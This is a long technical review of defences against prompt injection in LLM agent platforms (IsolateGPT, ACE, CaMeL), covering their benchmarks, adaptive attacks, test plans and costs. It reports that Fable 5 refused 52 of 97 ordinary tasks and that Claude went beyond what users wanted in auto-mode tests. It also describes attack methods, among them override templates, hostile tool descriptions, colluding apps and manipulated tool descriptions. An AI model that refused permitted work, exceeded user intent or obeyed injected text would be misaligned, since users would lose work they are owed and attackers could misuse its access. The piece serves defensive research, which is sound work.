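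The reviewer is a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't read tool outputs or the agent's explanations, so neither can persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in tests, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted.

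In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. It might take a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Ambiguous requests make this much harder. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but an app platform will receive plenty of ambiguous requests, such as "Send them the usual documents," which specifies neither the recipients nor the files.

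An automated reviewer can also refer difficult cases to the user, which brings back the problems with consent. In one of Yan's groups, a model reviewed each action first and correctly referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### When an approved call changes its effect

Even a careful decision offers little protection if the platform later does something different. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) studies this problem in platforms that use the MCP standard. A model writes a tool call based on the description it has read. While the call awaits the user's approval, the tool's operator may replace the software behind it. The approved text then runs on the new version, where it can mean something else.

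Their clearest example involves two versions of GitHub's MCP server. Both can create a code repository from a request that gives only its name. The newer version makes the repository private by default, and the older one makes it public. If the model writes the request for the newer version and the platform sends it to the older one, a repository meant to be private is created as public. Nobody has altered the request, and it passes every format check. Sometimes even the tool's description is the same in both versions.

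Kim and Kang also tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol and a tool they built for the test. While the platform waited for permission, they updated the tool so that leaving out the recipient had a different effect. The platform carried out the new effect in all 12 calls that were waiting during an update. An attacker who controls how calls are routed could cause this on purpose, but an ordinary update or rollback can also cause it.

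The dialog in IsolateGPT is about a message between two apps, and the system's temporary identifier refers to a spoke, not to a particular version of the app's software. An app whose functions run on a remote server can change while the dialog is open. With permanent grants, months can pass between approval and use, and the user may be relying on a decision about software that has since been replaced.

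The simplest remedy is to tie each approval to an exact version and ask again after any change. This is safe, but it means asking again even after harmless updates. Kim and Kang instead record the version for which the model wrote the call, along with at most one replacement that would have the same effect on that call. In their comparison, three pending calls would have stayed private after an update and three would have become public. Their system completed the first three and blocked the others, while exact version matching blocked all six. Their system requires someone to analyse the tool's source code in advance, which many third-party developers won't provide.

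*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) ties approval to the effect the user saw, such as a payment of a certain amount to a certain recipient. With simulated users, this approach completed all 97 ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark and needed an average of 0.75 prompts per task, far fewer than IsolateGPT might need for a single email.

But fewer prompts help only if the platform asks about the right actions. In another simulation, which assumed that users become more likely to approve with each prompt, the platform asked only about amounts and new recipients. Attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that the platform allowed without asking. An attacker could also split a large payment into pieces too small to trigger a prompt. This always worked unless the platform limited the total, which blocked every attempt.

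## Testing whether the isolation holds

Testing an isolated platform requires a set of attacks, a rule for deciding whether each one succeeded, and an unprotected platform for comparison. Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT with the InjecAgent attack set and counted permission dialogs. Li and colleagues tested ACE with the same set but counted calls to an attacker's app, so the two headline results can't be compared directly.

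### What InjecAgent contains

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each request uses a different app to fetch text that outsiders can write, such as a product review, a shared note or an email. Thirty of the instructions are meant to harm the user directly, for example by moving money or unlocking a door (510 cases), and 32 are meant to steal data (544 cases). Li and colleagues, who adapted the benchmark for ACE, count 52 attacker apps where the original paper has 62 attacker tools, but the number of cases is the same.

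In one case, the user asks whether a dentist has good reviews, and one of the reviews contains an instruction to book an appointment. The test assumes the agent has fetched the reviews correctly and covers only what it does next. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent calls the harmful tool. A data-theft attack succeeds only if the agent fetches the private data and then sends it to the attacker. No real app runs, so GPT-4 makes up the data the agent would have fetched.

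Every case comes in two versions. The base version contains only the attacker's instruction, and the enhanced version adds a fixed sentence before it telling the model to ignore everything earlier. With GPT-4 as the agent, the attack success rate rose from 24% in the base version to 47% in the enhanced version. With Claude 2, it fell from about 11% to 3%, perhaps because the fixed sentence made the attack easier to recognise.

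### Dialogs in IsolateGPT

Wu and colleagues used the enhanced version and added 544 attacks on data stored in the platform's own memory, for 1,598 in total. Of these, 20.2% succeeded against VanillaGPT, their platform without isolation. IsolateGPT shows a permission dialog when an attack tries to reach another app or the hub's data. A dialog appeared in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning.

The added attacks make both figures look better. Working back from the rates for each category, about 29% of the original 1,054 attacks succeeded against VanillaGPT, but only 3% of the added ones did. IsolateGPT showed a dialog in about 11% of the original attacks and 2% of the added ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the low rates on the added attacks mainly to the wording of the benchmark's prompts. The prompts refer to data by names that the platform's memory may not use, and a real attacker could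 try other names.

The 7.6% is the share of attacks, about 122 cases, whose success depended on the user granting permission, as Wu and colleagues point out. A user who approved half of the dialogs would admit about 61 attacks (3.8% of the total). The professional testers in Anthropic's coding study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate about 105 attacks (6.6%) would get through. These are rough upper estimates, because an attack that sends an email or makes a purchase needs a further approval. Even a user who approved everything would admit at most 7.6%, well below VanillaGPT's 20.2%.

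The perfect warning rate is less impressive if harmless requests also trigger warnings. In a November 2025 comparison of defences, Ji and colleagues measured false alarms on the 97 ordinary tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. IsolateGPT wrongly flagged about 23% of them, with the highest rate, 32.5%, for office work such as email and calendars. Users who see that many false alarms may stop taking the warnings seriously.

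### What ACE's 100% measures

Li and colleagues report that ACE passed all 1,054 InjecAgent cases with every planning model they used. A case passes unless the platform calls any of the attacker's apps.

This rule doesn't measure whether the user got a true answer. ACE would pass even if the dentist's reviews were invented, as long as no attacker app ran. It would also pass if the request failed completely, and a platform that refused every request would score 100%, because the security score doesn't depend on whether the user's own app worked.

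ACE's result follows from its design, because none of the platform's own models reads an app's output. VanillaGPT's 20.2% is a measured rate that could change with another model or a better-worded attack, so its reliability depends on how the researchers chose their attacks and how hard they tried to make them succeed.

Test statistics are also less informative when the design guarantees the result. The 1,054 cases combine 17 requests with 62 instructions, so they aren't independent random samples of all possible attacks, and an attacker doesn't choose at random. Zero failures therefore can't establish that the true failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, as it would for random samples. Running another 10,000 cases of the same kind would add almost no evidence, because they would all test the same property.

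The assessor's time is better spent looking for exceptions to that property, where a model does read an app's output, perhaps through an error message, a retry or a feature added later. CaMeL's planning model was also supposed to be separate from app outputs, until an error message quoted one. A single exception would break the guarantee, even if none of the 1,054 cases triggered it.

Testing should also check whether the guarantee covers the harm in question. ACE failed a few cases when Ji and colleagues tested it on Agent Security Bench, whose attacker tools resemble legitimate ones. In one case, the user asked how recent economic changes affected clients' investments. The request needed the MarketDataApi tool, but ACE matched it to the attacker's MarketAnalysisTool. The guarantee held because no output had influenced a model, but the attacker's tool still ran.

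Such failures occurred in one to three of 2,040 cases, depending on how the attack was worded. An assessor should decide before the test whether an attacker's app that ran only because it seemed to suit the request counts as a failure, because the same log can give a score of 100% or slightly less.

### The same attacks on several defences

In their comparison, Ji and colleagues ran most of the defences with GPT-4o. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded on each benchmark. Besides the systems already described, it includes Task Shield, which uses extra models to check each tool call against the user's task, and Progent, which enforces written rules about which calls an agent may make.

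| Defence | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.62% | 31.04% | 2.66% |
| IsolateGPT | 0.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ACE | Not run | 0.12% | 0.00% |
| CaMeL | 1.21% | 7.15% | 0.00% |
| Task Shield | 0.94% | 0.32% | 0.00% |
| Progent, hand-written rules | 0.00% | 0.00% | Not run |

InjecAgent's attacks now fail too often to distinguish between these defences. Against GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with no defence, they succeeded in only 2 of the 1,054 base cases and 54 of the enhanced ones. A platform built on a newer model could stop nearly all of them without isolation, so an assessor who records no successful attacks should first check that the attacks work on the unprotected version.

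The figures for individual systems also need care. Progent's perfect score came from rules that the researchers wrote by hand using a lot of prior knowledge, and its attack success rate was 4.63% when a model wrote the rules. They tested CaMeL without its manually configured parts, which may have made it look weaker than a carefully configured installation. IsolateGPT often failed to finish ordinary tasks in this study, which gave attacks fewer chances to take effect. Its zero on InjecAgent doesn't contradict the 122 dialogs that Wu and colleagues recorded, since the model was newer and Ji and colleagues probably treated a flagged call as blocked.

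Still, defences that restrict what an agent can do mostly did better than those that rely on a model to recognise attacks. LlamaFirewall, which takes the second approach, let through 13.75% of attacks on Agent Security Bench because its checking model sometimes generated a spurious reason why a malicious call might be useful. These results hold only under the weak threat model, in which Ji and colleagues assume that tool descriptions and the agent's memory are trustworthy.

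### Attackers who adapt

On AgentDojo, attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded between 3.66% and 47.69% of the time, depending on the wording of the template around the attacker's instruction. A fixed attack set samples a few such templates. Once the set is public, developers can also tune their defences to it, deliberately or not, whereas a real attacker can read about the defence and keep trying.

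*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had published attack success rates near zero. The automated methods tried many versions of an attack, scored the results, and used the best ones to produce the next round. The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, over 90% of attacks succeeded.

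Two of these defences modify the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks from AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

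These results don't apply directly to isolation, because both defences let the model read the hostile text and try to make it resist, while ACE removes the text. Better wording can't defeat a barrier that no model controls, but it might defeat the parts of the platform where a model reads an app's text. An adaptive tester should therefore start with those parts, such as the planner in IsolateGPT or the matching step in ACE.

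Ji and colleagues tried a modest version of this on isolated systems. They had a language model rewrite each attack to reach the same goal with tools the user's request would probably need. For example, an attack that emailed the user's unread messages to a stranger became one that saved them in a file and shared the file. A plan for a task involving cloud files would probably include both saving and sharing a file. A second model checked that the new version still served the attacker's purpose.

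With these 949 rewritten attacks, the success rate against IsolateGPT rose from 0.48% to 1.91%, and against CaMeL from 0.95% to 1.90%. That is about 18 successes for each system, so the exact ratios mean little. The scoring also changed, because a model had to judge the rewritten attacks, whereas AgentDojo normally checks the resulting state of the environment. Nobody repeatedly refined the attacks against each defence, so I think 1.91% is a low estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve.

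Ji and colleagues defend using fixed templates by arguing that real attackers have limited computing power and little knowledge of the system. This is plausible for someone who sends a single malicious email, but less so for an app developer, who can install the platform, submit hundreds of requests and publish only the version whose attack works. IsolateGPT's code is public, which makes this easier.

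A test with hostile tool descriptions can miss a successful attack if it checks only whether the attacker's app ran. In the attacks that Shi and colleagues studied, the planner may never call the tool with the poisoned description. They planted the hostile text in rarely used tools and targeted frequently used, sensitive ones, such as the tool for sending money. They also wrote versions to mislead Progent and Drift, two defences that generate security rules automatically. Attacks succeeded fairly often against all five existing defences they tried, so good results against hostile outputs are weak evidence of protection against hostile descriptions.

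### A test plan

For every request, the assessor needs the plan as first written, all the text that each model read and where it came from, every call with its inputs, every message between apps, and every permission dialog with the user's answer. The platform's ordinary logs may not include all of this. The assessor should ideally run each test first without the attack, to record normal behaviour, and then with the attack but without isolation, to check whether the attack works at all. Each test needs several runs because model behaviour varies. The results should separate attacks that software blocked from those that only a user's refusal stopped.

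To test the hostile description, the assessor installs both ride apps, changes only QuickRide's description, and compares the plans for a fare request before and after the change. The platform has failed if MetroHail disappears from the plan or if a call appears that the request doesn't explain. Another sign of failure is an input, such as an account number, that appears in neither the request nor any earlier output. In ACE, the description can't reach the first plan, so the assessor checks the record of which app the platform matched to each placeholder and what the translation functions do.

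A hostile output should contain a harmless instruction, such as a call to a dummy app, and a unique, searchable marker. Failure can be an unplanned call, a planned call with a different recipient or amount, or a difference between the fare MetroHail returned and the fare the user saw. If the marker appears in the input of ACE's planning model, the guarantee is broken, even if the attack had no effect in that run. In IsolateGPT, some model has to read the output, so the marker indicates a failure only if it reaches the planner.

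To test for contaminated memory, the assessor makes two unrelated requests in a row, without the reset that Wu and colleagues performed after each attack. An app's reply to the first request contains the hostile text. The platform fails if the second plan includes an app that it leaves out when memory is clean, or if a warning that normally appears is missing. Searching for the marker isn't enough, because a model may have paraphrased the text when it summarised the conversation. ACE doesn't support follow-up requests, so the assessor records "not applicable" for it rather than "passed".

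Collusion needs two hostile apps that each behave acceptably alone, one with access to private data and the other with permission to contact an outside server. The assessor plants a fake medical record where only the first app can read it and watches the test server that the second app contacts. A failure appears in the logs as a value passing from the first app to the second without the necessary clearance or consent, or as an ordinary field, such as a reference number, that changes with the contents of the record. But if both apps can contact their developers, they can combine their data outside the platform. The hub's logs will then show two normal connections, and the only evidence will be the fake record appearing on the test server.

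Denial of service is easy to overlook, because a platform that stops working also stops calling attacker apps. QuickRide can fail to reply, return far too much data, or flood the user with permission requests. The log should show that the platform cut off QuickRide, named it as the cause, and then completed the call to MetroHail. If the planned call to MetroHail is missing and the request ends with a general error, one app has disabled another. A long run of permission requests from one app is also a failure, even if the user eventually gets an answer.

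False but well-formed data leaves the fewest signs of failure in the logs. If QuickRide quotes $15 for a ride that costs $22, the value is still a valid number, so the plan runs as written and no warning appears. The assessor can recognise the failure only by comparing the answer with the true fare. On a live platform, the nearest substitute is to store each quote with the name of the app that gave it and compare it with the later charge.

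## Measuring what isolation costs in capability, time and money

An assessor can measure how isolation affects capability, speed and expense by running the same ordinary requests on two platforms that use the same model, one with isolation and one without. Wu and colleagues did this with IsolateGPT and VanillaGPT. IsolateGPT was slower and more expensive, but they report no loss of functionality.

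### Equal scores on simple tasks

Wu and colleagues used four benchmarks from LangChain. The first has 20 queries in which the platform must type a given string with a single typewriter app. The second has 20 similar queries but replaces the typewriter with 26 apps, one for each letter, and a query may need up to 13 of them. The third has 21 queries about linked database records and requires apps to work together. The fourth has 42 queries in which the platform must extract structured data from the text of an email, which needs no app.

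VanillaGPT and IsolateGPT both completed every typing query and answered 95% of the database queries correctly (20 out of 21). For the emails, Wu and colleagues measured how closely each answer resembled the expected text. VanillaGPT scored 0.71 and IsolateGPT scored 0.70.

VanillaGPT and IsolateGPT made slightly different mistakes on the database queries. The paper's percentages are consistent with seven mistakes each. VanillaGPT called an unexpected app twice and left out an expected one once, while for IsolateGPT those counts were reversed. Only one mistake by each system led to a wrong answer.

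These benchmarks are too simple and too small to support a general claim about functionality. The typing queries test whether the hub can find the right apps and call them in order, but a letter app never returns a long document or an ambiguous reply. Even if the 20 typing queries in a benchmark were a random sample, a perfect score would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 14%.

The test software also granted every permission automatically, so no task failed, as the flight booking had, because a user refused to share something. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real platforms may face more complex requests. IsolateGPT often failed to finish ordinary work on the harder AgentDojo tasks that Ji and colleagues used.

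### How much slower IsolateGPT is

Wu and colleagues report that the overhead was under 30% for 78 of the 103 queries (75.73%). But 62 of the 103 used one app or none, and isolation adds little time to those. The table shows the average time per query.

| Type of query | Number | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s | 10% |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s | 22% |
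| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s | 116% |
| Collaborating apps | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s | 99% |

IsolateGPT took 56% longer than VanillaGPT across all 103 queries combined. If the overhead was under 30% for all 62 simple queries, it was also under 30% for 16 of the other 41, and the remaining 25 must have taken more than twice as long in total as on VanillaGPT.

The delay grows with the number of apps a query uses. On the 26-app typing benchmark, queries that used fewer than three apps took 20 seconds instead of 13, while those that used six to ten took 85 seconds instead of 36.

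A platform's overall slowdown therefore depends on what its users ask for. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 need no app, 20 need several apps, and 20 need apps to collaborate. Using the averages from the paper, the total times in seconds are:

VanillaGPT: 60 × 19.502 + 20 × 30.292 + 20 × 24.728 ≈ 2,271

IsolateGPT: 60 × 21.422 + 20 × 65.304 + 20 × 49.256 ≈ 3,577

That is an increase of 58%. If only 20 requests need no app and there are 40 of each other type, the total rises from 2,591 to 5,011 seconds, or by 93%, and the average wait per request rises from 26 to 50 seconds. People who install many apps probably have a load closer to this mix, and they have the most to gain from isolation. The totals exclude time users spend on permission dialogs.

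### Where the time and money go

The sandbox itself adds very little time. Planning and memory retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant earlier conversations, account for about 98% of the extra time with several apps and 97% with collaborating apps. The rest includes starting processes and passing messages.

Most of this extra work happens in the spokes. With several apps, the spokes account for 80% of the extra time and the hub for 17%. Each spoke's model makes its own plan, and IsolateGPT gives that model the full list of functions available on the platform in case it needs one. The hub also has to search all the installed apps for a suitable one.

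Wu and colleagues suggest several ways to save time. Their tests started every spoke from scratch with no stored data, but in normal use a spoke could keep running and would already hold some of what it needs. The platform could also do some of the planning and memory retrieval in parallel. The hub could start with the apps the user calls most often, or match requests to a prepared template for each app. Developers could declare which functions their app is likely to need, so that its spoke has fewer to consider.

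They did not measure any of these savings. Improving the hub alone would not help much. If its planning and memory retrieval took no time, a query with several apps would still take about 59 seconds on average, nearly twice as long as on VanillaGPT. Some of the savings could also affect competition between apps. If the hub checks frequently used apps first, a new ride app may find it harder to win requests away from MetroHail.

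The percentages might be lower with real apps. The benchmark apps ran in only a few milliseconds, but an app that contacts a remote server could take several seconds on either platform. Isolation would still add the same amount of time, but that would be a smaller share of the total.

Wu and colleagues calculated the monetary cost of only 10% of the queries, about ten, and found that IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much. This result could change considerably with the number of apps those queries used.

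Falling model prices reduce the extra dollars spent on isolation, but not the cost ratio between systems with and without it. Wu and colleagues note that an August 2024 version of GPT-4o cost about a twelfth as much as the GPT-4 version they tested. At that price and with the same number of tokens, IsolateGPT would cost about 15% of what VanillaGPT had cost on the older model. But a competitor without isolation would get the same discount and still pay much less per request.

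The tests used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the measured times and prices are now mostly out of date. The ratios between the two platforms may be less outdated, because they depend on how many model calls each platform makes and how much text each call contains. Confirming this would require running both platforms again with a current model.

### How many tasks ACE completes

Li and colleagues measured ACE's utility with the user requests in InjecAgent, the attack benchmark. They counted a request as matched if ACE found the installed app that the request needed, and as executed if the matched app then ran without an error. ACE uses one model to write the abstract plan and can use another to match apps to the plan's placeholders.

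| Planning model | Matching model | Matched | Executed, of those matched | Completed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3-mini | 82.1% | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.5% | 85.3% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.3% | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 55.3% | 85.4% | 47.2% |

When o3-mini replaced GPT-4o as the matching model, the overall score rose from 47.2% to 75.2%. GPT-4o was much worse than o3-mini at recognising that an installed app suited a placeholder. GPT-4o wrote the abstract plans in both cases, so the plans were not the main reason for the low score.

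The main evaluation does not compare ACE with an undefended system, so the 75.2% completion rate does not show how much capability ACE gives up for security. The loss would be about 25 percentage points if an ordinary agent completed every request, but about 10 if it completed 85%.

InjecAgent is also a poor test of utility. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benchmark doesn't support measuring utility because its tool calls are fixed in advance. Li and colleagues had to adapt the apps to their platform and define success themselves. The benchmark has only 17 different user requests, so always failing one of them would lower ACE's score by about six points.

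Planning without a list of the installed apps causes some of the failures. The planner might create one placeholder for finding a document and another for summarising it, when the user has a single app that does both. The failed search for a future flight was this kind of mismatch. A better matching model can reduce these failures by matching descriptions that mean the same thing but are worded differently, but it can't redesign the plan.

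Mismatched formats cause other failures. Even with the best pair of models, 8.3% of the matched requests failed during execution. Li and colleagues explain that the placeholder and the real app may expect different inputs, so the translation code may pass a value to the wrong input. App outputs can be mismatched too, as in the test where ACE looked for a Dropbox file's size in the wrong place.

ACE can also fail because none of its own models reads what an app returns. Suppose the drive app finds two annual reports and replies by asking which one the user wants. An ordinary agent could work out the answer from the request or ask the user. ACE's program would treat the question as text and might attach it to the email as if it were the report. Most InjecAgent requests only fetch something, so the 75.2% is probably weak evidence about failures of this kind.

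The main evaluation gives no timings or costs either, but ACE's design suggests what they would depend on. ACE calls a model twice to write the abstract plan, then once for each combination of placeholder and plausible app. A plan with two placeholders and three plausible apps for each would need eight calls before any app runs. The six matching calls don't depend on each other, so the platform could make them at the same time. Once the program starts, the platform itself needs no further model calls. ACE may therefore be slow to start but cheap for repetitive work such as renaming 50 files, where an ordinary agent might call the model again after each file.

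### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL avoids some of ACE's difficulties because its planner reads the tool descriptions and can send untrusted text to a second model to interpret. But the planner still has to write the program before it has the data.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL completed 53.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks and an undefended agent completed 83.0%. The size of this gap is uncertain because they compared their own run of the undefended agent with CaMeL's published score, which has a margin of error of about 10 points. They used the published score because they could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results.

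Attacks reverse this result. When the data contained planted instructions, CaMeL completed 54.5% of users' tasks, while the undefended agent completed 50.0%. But CaMeL would complete more tasks overall only if attacks reached about 87% of requests. The argument for using it therefore depends more on the harm it prevents, such as stolen documents and fraudulent payments, than on the extra tasks it completes under attack.

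Cheaper defences can keep more capability. Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose a filter that uses a language model to remove suspicious instructions from each tool's output. With this filter, the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks, and none of the attacks in that test succeeded. CaMeL completes fewer tasks, but it offers a structural guarantee that the filter can't, because the filter depends on a model recognising hostile text.

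Estimates of CaMeL's overhead vary widely. Debenedetti and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, report that it uses a median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a competing defence, reports that CaMeL took between ten and a hundred times as long as an undefended agent. The *AttriGuard* tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and every task was under attack.

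Different models and conditions probably explain part of this discrepancy. The token figures are also medians, which barely reflect a few very long runs, while *AttriGuard* reports an average time. CaMeL can have its planner correct a program that fails, so a model that writes many faulty programs could produce such runs.

For comparison, *AgentSentry* (2026) checks an agent's actions while it works but doesn't isolate apps. With Qwen3-Max, it increased the average time for ordinary AgentDojo tasks from 17 to 38 seconds. Shi and colleagues compared their Tool-Guard defence with Progent and Drift, which both restrict tool calls with rules, on ordinary AgentDojo tasks using GPT-4o-mini. The table gives tokens and time as multiples of an undefended agent's.

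| Defence | Tokens | Time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | About 2.8 (median) | 10 to 100 | Debenedetti and colleagues for tokens, *AttriGuard* for time |
| Tool-Guard | 1.45 | 3.7 | Shi and colleagues |
| Progent | 3.7 | 1.2 | Shi and colleagues |
| Drift | 4.1 | 7.3 | Shi and colleagues |
| AgentSentry | 2.5 | 2.2 | *AgentSentry* |

Token use is a poor guide to waiting time. Progent uses far more tokens than Tool-Guard but is much faster. A model can read a long input fairly quickly, but the delays from separate model calls add up if each call has to wait for the one before. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also attributes much of the delay that defences cause to supervising models that run one after another.

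The same survey found that Progent took less than 80% as long as an undefended agent, but Shi and colleagues found it 20% slower than one. A defence can save time by refusing calls and ending a task early, so timings mean little unless the assessor also counts completed tasks.

### Results with newer models

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models: Fable 5, GPT-5.5, the older GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the systems they studied, a central agent delegates work to specialised agents, each with its own tools. This resembles IsolateGPT's hub and spokes, except that an agent here may have several tools.

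The main utility test used AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks in managing industrial equipment. A central agent can call on four specialised agents, and a language model judges the result. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points, which implies an average of about 27 points for the other three.

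A stricter version, called multi-CaMeL, prevents an agent from putting data it has received from tools into the instructions it writes for another agent. The data travels separately, in variables that the receiving agent's planner can't read. This lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models. With 112 tasks, each score has a margin of error of up to about nine points, so the difference between the two versions could be due to chance. The drop from an undefended system's score is much clearer.

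Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes the result of one call showed that the task needed another step. An undefended agent could add that step, but CaMeL could only follow paths already in its program.

In other cases, an agent couldn't find the requested data and returned something similar. For example, it might return July readings when the task required June. The central agent's program didn't check for this and continued with the wrong month.

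These results may understate CaMeL's drawbacks in practice. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any security policies, so no task failed because a policy blocked a legitimate call. They also had to fully describe the format of each tool's output. An ordinary agent can work out the format after it receives a reply, but CaMeL's planner has to write the code that reads the reply before the reply arrives. The researchers consider writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job for a fixed set of tools. On an open marketplace, thousands of developers would have to supply them and update them whenever their apps changed.

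A second test, based on AgentDojo, showed a similar pattern. The two strongest models lost much less than GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the loss didn't shrink steadily as models improved. Fable 5's results there are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks on safety grounds. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect it recognised that the benchmark was designed around attacks, and also report its scores without those refusals.

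### Which losses better models can reduce

A stronger planner can anticipate more of what might go wrong. In one AssetOpsBench task, the user asks which sensors on a chiller, a large cooling machine, are relevant to an overheating compressor. Fable 5 wrote a program that gets the list of sensors from one agent and passes it to a second agent that matches sensors to faults. If the second agent returns an error, the program sends it a more general question that doesn't depend on the list. The program also checks the final answer. An undefended agent could have improvised the fallback question after seeing the error, but Fable 5 had to write it into the program in advance.

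A good planner could also add a check that the returned readings are for June. Better models should make fewer mistakes when they match apps and translate formats, as ACE's improvement with o3-mini suggests. Accurate documentation also helps, because even an excellent model can't reliably guess what an undocumented app will return.

Some losses follow from the design. Suppose the user asks for the annual report, and the drive app replies that the company has moved it to a new archive. If CaMeL's program contains no call to an archive app, CaMeL can't add one without making a new plan. A better planner might plan for this case, but it can't list every place where a file might be. ACE's inability to interpret replies is also part of its design, so better models won't remove it.

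Faster models reduce the wait, but the platform still pays for the additional calls. If every model call took a tenth as long, IsolateGPT's average time with several apps would fall from about 65 to 6.5 seconds, and VanillaGPT's from 30 to 3. The ratio would stay the same, but most users would probably mind an extra 3.5 seconds much less than an extra 35.

Undefended agents also benefit from better models, so the gap in capability won't necessarily close. When a task's steps are predictable, a strong planner may write a program that works almost as well as an agent that can change its plan. But on tasks such as diagnosing a software fault, a stronger undefended agent may get better at using unexpected results, which a fixed program can't do.

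## One central hub or several places of control

Better models may make a central hub faster and more capable, but they won't reduce how much it controls. IsolateGPT and ACE both assign planning and message-passing to one hub. Builders can instead divide these jobs, for example by letting apps exchange messages directly or by moving planning out of the component that enforces the rules.

### The case for one hub

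Suppose a software company uses several agents to review and release code. An outsider hides an instruction in a comment on a proposed change. One agent reads the comment and stores a summary of it in memory. Another agent later trusts the summary and releases malicious code. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this scenario to argue for a single mandatory layer of checks around agents. Each agent seems to be doing its normal job, so only software that can trace the text from the comment to the release can detect the attack.

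A central hub has the user's request, the plan and every message between apps, so it can detect, for example, that the account number in a payment came from a stranger's email. Hostile apps have no direct channel to each other inside the platform. After an incident, an investigator can work from one log instead of collecting partial records from a dozen developers, one of whom may be the attacker.

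Zou and colleagues also point out that separate security products tend to label the origin of data in incompatible ways, so an attacker who gets past one can undermine the others. This is a good argument for enforcing the rules in one place, but it doesn't show that the same component should also choose the apps.

### What the hub accumulates

In the flight example, isolation can keep information about the user's heart surgery from the travel app, but the hub still has it, along with the user's travel plans, emails and files. This shifts some of the risk to the user from the individual apps to the company that runs the hub.

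Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue that agents controlled by large platform companies will serve those companies' interests. An agent that has learned a user's habits over years gives better service than a new one, which makes it harder to switch. The company can also use the agent to enforce its rules on what people do online, and to favour its own products or those of firms that pay it. This is a position paper, so it gives reasons to expect these outcomes but doesn't measure them.

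Central control also makes failures more serious. A hub crash cuts the user off from every app, rather than just the one lost when a spoke crashes. An attacker who controls the hub can reach every app the user has connected, and the attacks on IsolateGPT's planner suggest that an attacker may be able to gain that control without breaking into a server.

### Bias among equivalent apps

The hub's choice of apps determines which developers get work. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested how seven models choose between apps that can do the same job. They assembled ten groups of five interchangeable online services, such as five weather services, and generated 100 requests for each group. Models tend to favour whatever comes first in a list, so the researchers ran each request five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once.

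If there are K services and service i receives a share Pᵢ of the calls, they define the bias as:

δ = ½ (|P₁ − 1/K| + … + |P_K − 1/K|)

This measure of bias is the share of calls that would have to move for every service to get an equal number. With five services, it ranges from 0 to 0.8, which it reaches when one service gets every call. The researchers calculated it for services and for positions in the list, then averaged the two. The averages ranged from 0.25 for Qwen3 235B to 0.38 for GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bias between services alone was 0.37, almost half the maximum.

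Five of the seven models mostly favoured the same services, so a developer who loses out on one platform may lose out on others too. Equal shares are a debatable standard, since some services may be faster or more reliable. But the models chose from names, descriptions and input formats, which are weak evidence of quality. The study includes no models from 2026, and larger models showed less bias.

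The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the wording of the request. Promotional language had little consistent effect. A developer can do much better by automating the search for effective wording. The method in *ToolTweak* (2025) repeatedly rewrites a tool's name and description, and it raised the tool's share of calls from about 20% to as much as 81%. Paraphrasing all descriptions before the model read them reduced the effect. *Les Dissonances*, by Li and colleagues, describes hostile tools that can stop a competitor's tool from running.

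Training can also create a preference. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small model on about 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-detection service, and that service's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below an equal share of 20%. A platform owner could influence its planner in the same way, and a review of the app descriptions would not reveal it.

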